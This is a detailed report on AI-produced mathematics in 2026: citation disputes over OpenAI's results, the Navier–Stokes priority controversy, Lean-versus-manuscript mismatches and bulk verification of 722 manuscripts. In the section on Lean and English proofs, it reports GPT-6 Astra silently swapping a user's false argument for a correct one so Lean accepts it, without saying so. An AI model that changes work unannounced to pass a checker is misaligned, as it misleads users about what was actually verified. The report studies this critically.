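Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints about the sphere packing and non-sofic results. For sphere packing, Astra showed that equal balls can fill at most a fraction of about 2<sup>−0.604*d*</sup> of *d*-dimensional space when *d* is large. The exponent in the previous bound, from 1978, was about −0.599*d*. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, one of five mathematicians who proved that a known packing in 24 dimensions is the densest possible, accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarizing his research. According to the magazine, the proof depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator published in 2016 and that OpenAI's manuscript presented as new. The article does not describe the argument, so readers can't judge from it how close the overlap is.

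The model's proof for the non-sofic group clearly overlaps with earlier work, since it uses theorems of Kun and of Kun and Thom as steps. But the Rényi Institute (2026), where Kun works, wrote on 4 August that the manuscript identifies both as principal inputs. The fault was in OpenAI's announcement, which described the ten problems as having "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". For this problem, that was true only in the sense that nobody had found a non-sofic group, since Kun and Thom had meanwhile proved much of what the proof needed.

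On 3 August, OpenAI withdrew the claim about a decade, according to Fournier-Facio. The company told Scientific American that it would also make small updates to the manuscript that week, consistent with academic practice.

### Whether it was misconduct

Miller told the magazine that OpenAI was ignoring other people's work "in a deliberate way" and that the problem looked "completely systematic". His *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (Miller, 2026) contrasts the missing credit with OpenAI's approving mention of the Leiden Declaration, a June statement by mathematicians that warns about missing attribution.

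OpenAI had warnings before August. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) recounts that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, deleted a post about ten Erdős solutions that GPT-5 had only looked up. In May 2026, the mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof pointed out that it lacked references to earlier work. Yet in August OpenAI gave at least some specialists very little time to look for similar gaps. Fournier-Facio saw an early version of the non-sofic proof the day before the announcement. Henry Yuen, whose 2016 theorem was the starting point for the quantum games result, received a draft a couple of days before the announcement and had not read it by then.

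The case against a finding of misconduct rests mainly on intent. United States federal policy, for example, counts plagiarism as research misconduct only if someone commits it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and excludes honest error. OpenAI credited Kun, Thom and Zhou in the manuscript, which it probably would not have done if it had meant to hide its use of others' ideas. Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that the company's mathematicians had done their best with attribution, and he blamed its "big PR machine" for the exaggeration. Careful human authors also miss references. Fournier-Facio added citations to his own note after two readers pointed out that they were missing.

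For the non-sofic group, "misleading publicity" is a fairer description than "plagiarism". The sphere packing complaint is more serious because it concerns the proof itself. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the 2016 argument and left it out. It is harder to rule out that OpenAI was reckless, since it chose to release ten results from so many fields at once and did not mention a systematic search for earlier work in its announcement.

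### Telling retrieval from rediscovery

A model might produce a published argument by looking it up, reproducing it from its training data, or working it out again. Its search logs can show whether it looked the argument up. Its raw reasoning might also contain the name of a paper or theorem, but OpenAI released only narratives that a model wrote afterwards using both the original reasoning and the finished manuscripts. A citation in a narrative could therefore have come from the manuscript, and a missing citation does not prove that the model worked independently.

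Close resemblance between two proofs is also evidence that one drew on the other. Two people solving the same problem may well arrive at the same main idea, but they are unlikely to choose the same notation, order of lemmas and unnecessary detours. ProofCouncil's proof about Möbius bands copied even the labels in Schwartz's argument, which makes independent discovery implausible.

The best test would be to train a model without the paper or later work that explains it, and see whether the model still finds the argument. This is expensive, and a failure could be due to chance. A cheaper experiment is to disconnect a model from the internet. Alpöge did this with Claude Fable after the announcement, using a generic prompt, and had solutions to five of the ten problems within a day, according to thezvi. Fable found essentially the same argument as Astra only for Ehrhart's conjecture, which makes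 it less likely that both models were repeating one published proof for the other four problems. But the sphere packing and non-sofic results were not among the five, and an offline model still has whatever it learned in training.

How Astra got the argument matters for judging the model, but it does not change the duty to cite. A mathematician who independently rediscovers a lemma and then learns of an earlier paper has to credit that paper. OpenAI had the same duty once Miller pointed out the earlier argument.

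### Who answers for a missing citation

Under OpenAI's attribution policy, nobody should claim human authorship of a proof that an AI system generated entirely. The company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and credits the mathematical arguments to its system. This is honest about who had the ideas, and it prevents employees from taking credit for theorems they did not prove.

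Correctness was the easiest thing to take responsibility for, because Lean had already checked most of it, but the policy does not mention citations. A model cannot answer a mathematician's complaint about a missing citation or face consequences for it, so someone at the company has to. OpenAI says people helped prepare the manuscripts, and finding and crediting earlier work is part of that job. Its spokesperson later told Scientific American that the company was meeting "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians", which must include citing sources.

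Even when a company accepts this responsibility, it can be hard to hold the company to it. Fournier-Facio thanks six people for comments that corrected or improved his note, and writes that such help is possible only when a paper has a named author with an email address. He points out that OpenAI's manuscript has no such author. Zhou also credits AI with most of a construction but takes sole responsibility for the paper's "mathematical statements, proofs, references, and final editorial decisions". OpenAI could likewise name the people responsible for each manuscript, including its references, without saying that they discovered the proof.

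### What a missing source changes

Lean's kernel accepts a lemma whether the model invented it or took it from a paper, so a missing citation doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, but it can make readers overestimate what the model did. Astra found a way to connect two existing theorems, and a group to which they applied. Someone who read only the announcement might have thought that it had built the theory behind the non-sofic group from scratch.

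The theorem is as significant as before, since it gives the first non-sofic group, but the method is less original than it seemed. In Erdős problem 397, by contrast, the answer itself turned out to be old. Fournier-Facio attributes most of the method's originality to the choice of statement. He adds that many similar statements are probably false or useless, and that a model can try a great number of them. Without a record of those attempts, nobody can tell how much the choice depended on judgement rather than on trying many statements.

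Using published theorems does not in itself reduce autonomy, because human mathematicians do it all the time. The proof stays in class A if Astra found and combined the theorems without help. But readers assume that an uncredited argument is the model's own work. If the central step in the sphere packing proof is Miller's, Astra did less of the mathematics than they would think from the manuscript, even though nobody guided it.

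Knowing a result's sources also helps mathematicians build on it. On 7 August, Kun and Thom posted a more robust construction of non-sofic groups that uses Astra's criterion. In October, *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group* (2026) extended the known examples to hyperbolic groups, a class central to modern geometry, and credited OpenAI with the first proof that non-sofic groups exist.

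## Navier–Stokes: two teams, two theorems and a dispute over priority

On 8 September 2026, five weeks after its ten results, OpenAI announced that a group of AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who had posted the Jacobian counterexample in July, had published closely related results, and Buckmaster had complained about OpenAI's conduct. In November the two posted a proof for a fluid with no outside force, the case most specialists care about.

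### Blowup and outside forces

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to every point of a fluid. If **u** is the velocity and *p* the pressure, then

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∆**u** + **f**,

and a second equation, ∇ · **u** = 0, keeps the fluid from being compressed. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves along. On the right are the push of the pressure, the viscosity (internal friction of strength ν, which evens out differences in speed) and any outside force **f**, such as gravity or a propeller. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, for a fluid without friction.

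The term (**u** · ∇)**u** contains the velocity twice, so fast motion can produce still faster motion. In the simpler equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*², if *x* starts at 1, then *x* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at time 1. Adding friction gives d*x*/d*t* = *x*² − ν*x*, where *x* dies away if it starts below ν but still becomes infinite if it starts above. Similarly, in a blowup of the Navier–Stokes equations, a smooth flow reaches infinite speed somewhere after a finite time. Real fluids are made of molecules and can't do this, so a blowup has no immediate practical consequences, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out.

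An outside force makes a blowup easier to construct, because one can write down almost any flow, substitute it into the equation and solve for **f**. But near a blowup, the resulting force normally becomes infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow whose acceleration, pressure and friction terms all grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

### Four ways to win the prize

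Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem in 2000. It lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them solves the problem.

| Statement | Region | Outside force | What has to be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all of three-dimensional space | none | Every smooth initial flow stays smooth forever |
| B | a box that repeats periodically | none | The same |
| C | all of three-dimensional space | smooth force allowed | Some initial flow and force lead to a breakdown |
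| D | a box that repeats periodically | smooth force allowed | The same |

A and C would both be true if fluids broke down only under special external forces. OpenAI's agents proved C and D for a fluid that starts at rest. This solved the official problem but did not show whether a fluid can break down without an external force.

In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett calls statement C a loophole. Most specialists want to know whether a fluid's own internal forces can cause a blowup. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepts that OpenAI has answered the prize question, but told Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved". The mathematician Diego Córdoba defended the forced version, arguing that every known fluid is under some outside force. Gravity does act on every fluid, but the force in OpenAI's proof is nothing like gravity, because it has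 to match the flow exactly. On 17 September three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to the unforced case, since its blowup disappears when the force does, but they did not rule out other methods.

Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

### The programme behind both efforts

Since 2013 most researchers have started from computer simulations of flows that seem to blow up. Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead built such flows by hand and allowed an outside force. By 2023 they had constructed a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but the force was too rough to meet the Clay conditions.

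Their method adds finer and finer ripples to a flow. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, writes the equation abstractly as *N*(*u*) = *f*, where *u* is the flow and *f* the force. Given a flow with *N*(*u*<sub>lo</sub>) = *f*<sub>lo</sub>, one looks for a ripple *u*<sub>hi</sub> such that

*N*(*u*<sub>lo</sub> + *u*<sub>hi</sub>) = *f*<sub>lo</sub> + *f*<sub>hi</sub>,

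where *u*<sub>hi</sub> is fairly large and *f*<sub>hi</sub> is tiny. The existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, and the ripple takes over just before the blowup time, as Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon. It then amplifies the next, finer ripple.

If a wave oscillates λ times per unit of length, its *m*-th derivative is roughly λ<sup>*m*</sup> times its height. So the total force has derivatives of every order only if *f*<sub>hi</sub> shrinks faster than every power of 1/λ. The ripples in the flow can shrink much more slowly. A ripple of height 1/√λ barely changes the speed, but its slope is about √λ, which grows without limit as the ripples get finer.

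Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had come closest, with the equation for a fluid seeping through a porous medium. According to Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, the pair proved that a solution of this equation can blow up under a force that is smooth in space but not in time. Both AI efforts made the force smooth in time as well, for different equations.

### A year of work and one week in September

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on this programme for about a year. Alpöge works at Anthropic, but Buckmaster describes the project as a private collaboration and says he paid for his group's tools from his research funds. They mainly used Claude and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress was slow until August, when a model generated a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster called it the "most horrendous" he had ever read, and the two began rewriting it to make it readable.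 The table shows what happened next and who reports it.

| Date | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blowups with smooth forces for the Euler equations and the Boussinesq equations, a simpler model | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | Lean accepts the Euler proof | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium problems have been solved and decides to test its model on all the open ones | OpenAI |
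| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour, who asks for details and offers computing power | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | GPT-6 Astra finishes the Lean version, and the two sides talk | both |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish three results, with Buckmaster's complaint | public |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its results on the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations | public |

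OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search. Staff gave statements A to D to separate groups of agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They also set easier problems, including the Euler equations without a force, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once.

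The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, roughly 4,000 times as many as Claude's work on the zeros of the zeta function. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes work would have cost $6.5 million, which is consistent with the estimate of "several million dollars" that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave Quanta Magazine.

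### What the two sides dispute

Both sides agree that a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge prompted OpenAI's effort, but they disagree about how much OpenAI knew and whether it benefited from the pair's work.

Buckmaster first became suspicious because of the forced version of the problem. Almost nobody else was working on that version, and he doubted that a model given only the problem would arrive at it within days. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck denied that OpenAI had used the pair's prompts or proofs. The magazine reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof nevertheless used a method similar to the pair's, but that its Euler proof was quite different.

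The similarity is weak evidence of a leak. If agents are given all four official statements, some will work on the forced ones, and they could find Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers online. But the similarity doesn't rule out a leak either, and neither do the dates. If the agents needed 88 hours and finished on 5 September, they started on 1 September or early on the 2nd. The Euler proof came at least 50 hours after they started, so OpenAI shifted its resources to Navier–Stokes no earlier than 3 September, the day of Buckmaster's email. The email did not name the problem, though Buckmaster is known for his work on fluids, and OpenAI says it made the shift because of the Euler proof. Dated prompts and internal messages could show whether anything else influenced the decision.

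The second question is whether OpenAI's new model was trained on Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, all of which they had put into Codex. Buckmaster says that when he asked, OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data but did not answer the question about training. OpenAI later wrote that no specific user data "was accessed in order to solve this problem". It added that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though this was unlikely. Buckmaster publicly questioned OpenAI's sentence about training since 28 August, according to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026). His Euler proof had passed Lean by that date. Only OpenAI could investigate whether the drafts were in the training data and, if so, whether they made any difference.

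The two accounts of the talks on 6 September also differ. OpenAI says it contacted the pair to offer a joint announcement that would recognise their priority, because it believed they too had solved Navier–Stokes. Its account does not mention the email of 3 September. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI proposed either to publish a day after the pair or to have him write up its result alone, and Bubeck wanted Alpöge left out because he works for Anthropic. Buckmaster says he refused, warned that he would go public, and got the reply "Why would you ruin your career?" Forkast reported that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". No recording or transcript of the calls is public. Buckmaster wrote that he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

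How the rumour reached OpenAI is known only from hearsay. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) writes that he had heard that Alpöge told colleagues at Anthropic he was close to a solution, and that the news reached OpenAI, possibly with some information about the method. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the news to "rumors on the internet". The earliest public post about the rumour that Woit could find was from 4 September, three days after OpenAI says it began work. Woit wants AI companies to publish their prompts, training data and dates with such results, which would settle most of these questions.

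### The Lean proof and the English proof

OpenAI published a 166-page manuscript along with the Lean proof. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) describes the formal result as a forced breakdown in ordinary space and in a periodic box, which matches statements C and D. But even if the main Lean statement is faithful, the English proof could be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that Lean has established the theorem but show that parts of the Lean proof differ from the manuscript.

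They begin with a school-level example in which a user gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, although the user's argument was still wrong.

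Their main example from OpenAI's manuscript is an inequality for functions of two variables that repeat in both directions. Let *N* be the rate of change in the direction (√2 − 1, 1). The task is to undo *N*: given a function *F* with average zero, find the function *N*⁻¹*F* whose rate of change in that direction is *F*. Write ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> for the largest value that *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *m* reaches. The two versions are

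manuscript: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> ≤ *C*<sub>*m*</sub> ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*+4</sub>

Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖<sub>*m*</sub> ≤ *K*<sub>*m*</sub> ‖*F*‖<sub>*m*+5</sub>

where *C*<sub>*m*</sub> and *K*<sub>*m*</sub> are constants. The Lean version is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative of *F*.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both split *F* into waves with whole-number frequencies *k* = (*k*₁, *k*₂). Undoing *N* divides each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)*k*₁ + *k*₂. Because √2 is irrational, this is zero only when both frequencies are zero, but it can be as small as about 1/|*k*|. Dividing by it can therefore enlarge a wave by a factor of about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives can add *m* more such factors. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves are no larger than about 1/|*k*|<sup>*m*+4</sup>, which leaves terms of about 1/|*k*|³. In two dimensions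 these have a finite sum, so the manuscript's inequality holds. The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it uses a cruder bound with terms of 1/|*k*|⁴.

This mismatch looks harmless, because the manuscript's argument is standard and a smooth function has as many derivatives as either version needs. Still, Lean did not check the manuscript's version of the inequality.

The reasoning differs more in the second example, a lemma establishing that two solutions with the same data must be identical. As part of the proof, the manuscript bounds the effect of pressure far from the centre using only the local size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean version's bound also uses the local size of that difference's gradient, and neither bound follows directly from the other. The manuscript cites a theorem about certain integral operators at this step, while the Lean proof uses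 a different argument that doesn't need the theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues explain that such changes are to be expected when a model revises its code until Lean accepts it, because the process does not reward preserving the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by replacing it. They found no false lemma in OpenAI's manuscript and do not claim that there is one. They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, even if it could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program ever stops). This result concerns all possible texts, so it gives little reason to distrust one particular manuscript.

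Readers therefore have to judge statement fidelity separately for the theorem and for each lemma. Checking the theorem is enough for someone who only wants to know whether statement C is true. Someone who wants to reuse a lemma or learn the method has to check the English text as well. By November other mathematicians were reworking the proof in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) and in the two-part project that includes *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026).

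### Blowup without a force

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, both in ordinary space and in a periodic box. This would make statements A and B false. On the same day they and Matei Coiculescu released a readable proof of blowup for the unforced Euler equations, which OpenAI's agents had already proved in *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*. Alpöge also released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that day.

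The Navier–Stokes proof follows what Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls one of the expected paths. It looks for a flow that keeps turning into a smaller, faster copy of itself. The equations permit such copies. If one takes a valid flow, halves its size, doubles its speed and lets everything happen four times as quickly, the result is also a valid flow. Suppose the first copy appears after one second. The next takes a quarter of a second and the one after that a sixteenth, so infinitely many fit into

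1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds.

The speed doubles each time and becomes infinite by then. The energy stays finite because each copy has four times the squared speed of the previous one in an eighth of the volume, and so half the energy.

Nobody has a formula for a flow that does this. The proof starts from an approximate solution found numerically, called the profile, and uses perturbation theory to show that an exact solution lies nearby. This works only if the profile's error is small enough. A computer has to establish that with interval arithmetic, which uses ranges certain to contain the true values instead of single rounded numbers.

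The Lean part has roughly 600,000 lines, but it assumes that a suitable profile exists. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, neither the numerical data nor a separate interval-arithmetic check had been released by 21 November. In place of the data, the paper includes a cryptographic hash, which will let readers confirm later that the file has not changed, and a promise to release the file "soon". According to the project's own notes, the code was patched on the day of release and not rebuilt afterwards.

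Lean had checked that a blowup follows if the profile exists, but outsiders could not yet check that the profile exists. OpenAI's forced theorem, which specialists found less interesting, had the more complete public verification. Tao wrote that the general strategy of the unforced proof was clear but that the proof still needed a proper, professional write-up.

### Who directed the work

Buckmaster and Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, which they credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Models generated at least the first full proof for the Euler equations, and the two mathematicians then spent weeks trying to understand it. Their September results probably belong in class C on Feng and colleagues' scale. The November proof probably does too, since it follows a known strategy and was produced with heavy use of Claude.

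OpenAI says its staff supplied no mathematical ideas, so its Navier–Stokes proof belongs in class A if that account is complete. The staff steered the search much more than Sumner did with "keep going". They decided that the Euler proof made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, gave that proof to the agents and arranged for groups to exchange ideas. Buckmaster says that OpenAI first told him the model had received only the problem statement, and that he learned about the team and the easier problems only later in the call. OpenAI's announcement now describes both, but it summarises the prompts instead of quoting them.

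Neither grade reflects how much the theorems depend on earlier work. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

### When a rumour is enough

Willison compares the episode to computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpublished flaw can be enough for others to find it using agents. A rumour that someone has solved a famous problem now gives an AI company a similar reason to spend millions of dollars on it. A company with 10,000 agents may need only four days to solve the problem, while the people who did the original work may still need a few weeks to write it up.

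The pair responded by publishing sooner. Buckmaster had wanted readers to see a readable argument first, not a bare Lean certificate, but he released an Euler paper that he himself called "AI slop". Tao regretted that outside events had forced the two to publish before they had fully digested their proofs. In November Buckmaster also posted the Navier–Stokes paper unpolished, explaining, "After last time, we couldn't risk waiting". In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Fortnow observes that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they can explain it.

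Mathematicians could also defend themselves by keeping their work secret. A commenter on Woit's post predicted that they would have to work as Andrew Wiles did on Fermat's Last Theorem, telling almost nobody for years. Secrecy would also deprive mathematicians of the kind of help that Buckmaster and Alpöge got from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. Another commenter thought Buckmaster should have worked with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead of "outgunning them by using LLMs". Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to finish the problem themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

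## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts: checking results released in bulk

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after announcing its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the same internal model. They report progress on 372 problems, including a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. There were far too many for specialists to read quickly, so other AI models and Lean did much of the checking.

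### One prompt per paper

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, whereas about 10,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes. Liu notes that OpenAI credited the manuscripts to itself and named no human authors. By this account, nearly all the arguments belong in class A on Feng and colleagues' scale. The two exceptions to the standard procedure were a result on the zeros of the zeta function, which a person edited for readability, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of shapes.

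OpenAI disclosed more about the 722 manuscripts than it had about its ten results in August. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the new results, estimates of the computing they used, and figures on how many problems the model tried.

### 372 results from 4,000 problems

OpenAI's 372 families of manuscripts are 9.3% of 4,000, and Aletheia's four new results were 0.6% of 700 Erdős problems, but the two rates measure different things. Mathematicians graded Aletheia's answers and rejected most of them before anyone counted the new ones. OpenAI sorted its manuscripts into the 372 families itself, and Liu reports that about half of the release was unverified when it appeared.

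A family of manuscripts does not necessarily solve the problem the model was given. Proving the weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is progress on the full hypothesis but does not settle it. Each family has 1.9 manuscripts on average, and some manuscripts prove versions of the same theorem in different ways. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results, so even the number of results is slightly uncertain.

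A stricter numerator would include only main theorems with a Lean proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, counts 290 theorems that came with some Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, which leaves about 252. If each of those belonged to a different problem, the rate would be 6.3%. Counting correct proofs without Lean code would raise the rate, but it would be lower if several theorems belonged to the same problem.

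The rate also depends on which 4,000 problems OpenAI chose. A list of neglected questions would give a higher rate than one like Adamczewski and Bloom's selection of hard Erdős problems.

OpenAI says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each failed attempt took the same amount, the total including failures was equivalent to about 32 hours for every family that OpenAI published. That is still a tiny fraction of the computing used in the Navier–Stokes search.

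### A sign error in three papers

The three withdrawn manuscripts concerned the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium problems. The conjecture is that, for a shape defined by polynomial equations, certain topological features called Hodge classes all come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. One of the manuscripts, *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, concerned Weil classes, which are Hodge classes on abelian varieties, the higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. Mathematicians have long used Weil classes to test the conjecture.

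The mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. None of them included Lean code, as Xena points out. Lean would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI had warned on release that results without a formal proof might have problems.

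By 9 October OpenAI had revised 14 other manuscripts. It repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified which assumptions and earlier results the arguments needed, and updated an outdated citation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). On 12 November Xena still reported three retractions.

Together, the withdrawals and these early revisions affect 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This is a minimum error rate, because it includes only mistakes found within three days. A low number of retractions a month later could mean that the manuscripts are mostly right, or that few people had read them closely.

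### What the Lean code covers

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Xena explains what a reader has to check before concluding that a theorem is correct, starting with whether the Lean statement matches the intended theorem. The post gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Manuscript 194 in OpenAI's release claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, and Xena's author suspects that the company published before it had finished some of the formalizations. Someone who knew only that the manuscript has Lean code could easily think that Lean had checked the whole proof.

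The code must also compile, which can take more computing power than most mathematicians have. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and the check had to wait until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. By mid-November, nobody had systematically made these checks on OpenAI's release, although Xena's author had no reason to expect them to fail.

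### One-sided verification

Without a formal proof, somebody has to read the argument. A model can read it first, but an AI referee can make two kinds of mistake. If it passes a wrong proof, an expert wastes time on it. If it rejects a correct one, a discovery may be lost. One-sided verification means catching as many wrong proofs as possible while rarely rejecting correct ones. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, express it as

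maximize TNR, subject to FNR ≤ τ.

Here TNR is the share of wrong proofs that the referee rejects, FNR is the share of correct proofs that it rejects, and τ is a small limit such as 5%. Overall accuracy would be a poor goal because correct proofs of hard problems are rare, so a referee that rejected every proof could be 95% accurate.

Their checking agent, OSVerify, looks for possible errors and judges their severity in separate steps. A proposer reads the whole proof, splits it in two and splits the halves again. It lists possible errors in each piece, with the full proof still available for context. A validator then takes these possible errors one at a time and classifies each 16 times, as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts for any one error. If three possible errors got 2, 5 and 13 such verdicts, the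 score would be 13/16. OSVerify rejects a proof whose score reaches its threshold.

The design relies on the idea that a model can judge a specific alleged error more easily than a whole proof. Nie and colleagues tested this with one model on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 at separating wrong proofs from correct ones, and 0.90 at separating serious errors from the rest.

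They compared OSVerify with a single judgement of the whole proof and with a vote among 16 such judgements. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b, which was deliberately chosen as a weak model. Putnam100 contains solutions to problems from a university competition, and Hard2Verify contains model-written solutions that experts have annotated. FirstProof-Eval has 59 wrong and 35 correct solutions to the First Proof problems. The table shows the percentage of wrong proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones.

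| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgement | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Vote among 16 judgements | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A method scores zero when it rejects so many correct proofs that it can stay within the limit only by passing everything. Making the referee harsher does not help. Nie and colleagues tried rejecting a proof if any of the 16 judgements was negative, and this rule also scored zero on FirstProof-Eval.

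The effect on experts' workload depends on *p*, the share of candidate proofs that are correct. For each correct proof that gets through, experts have to read on average

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) / (*p*(1 − FNR))

candidates. Suppose that 5% of the candidates are correct, slightly below the rate at which Aletheia's graded answers settled the intended Erdős question. Without a filter, experts read 20 candidates for each correct one. With the FirstProof-Eval figures and an FNR of 5%, they read about 14 after voting, 9 after OSVerify and between 8 and 9 after the trained version. This saves a lot of work, but most of what reaches the experts is still wrong.

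The benchmark figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for the comparison, which a user with new proofs can't do. FirstProof-Eval has only 35 correct solutions, so a 5% limit allows a single false rejection, and one or two borderline proofs could change the result noticeably.

### Eleven preprints and the Manin constant

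Nie and colleagues then ran OSVerify with stronger models on eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. The preprints' subjects include the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and quantum geometric Langlands. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after corrections.

Eleven out of eleven is much worse than 2.4%, but the figures are compatible. The eleven were ambitious papers that got a close reading, and most of the 722 had not had one. A "nontrivial mistake" is also much less serious than a false theorem. These errors still matter even where the main result holds, because a wrong lemma can mislead anyone who cites it, even if it is easy to repair.

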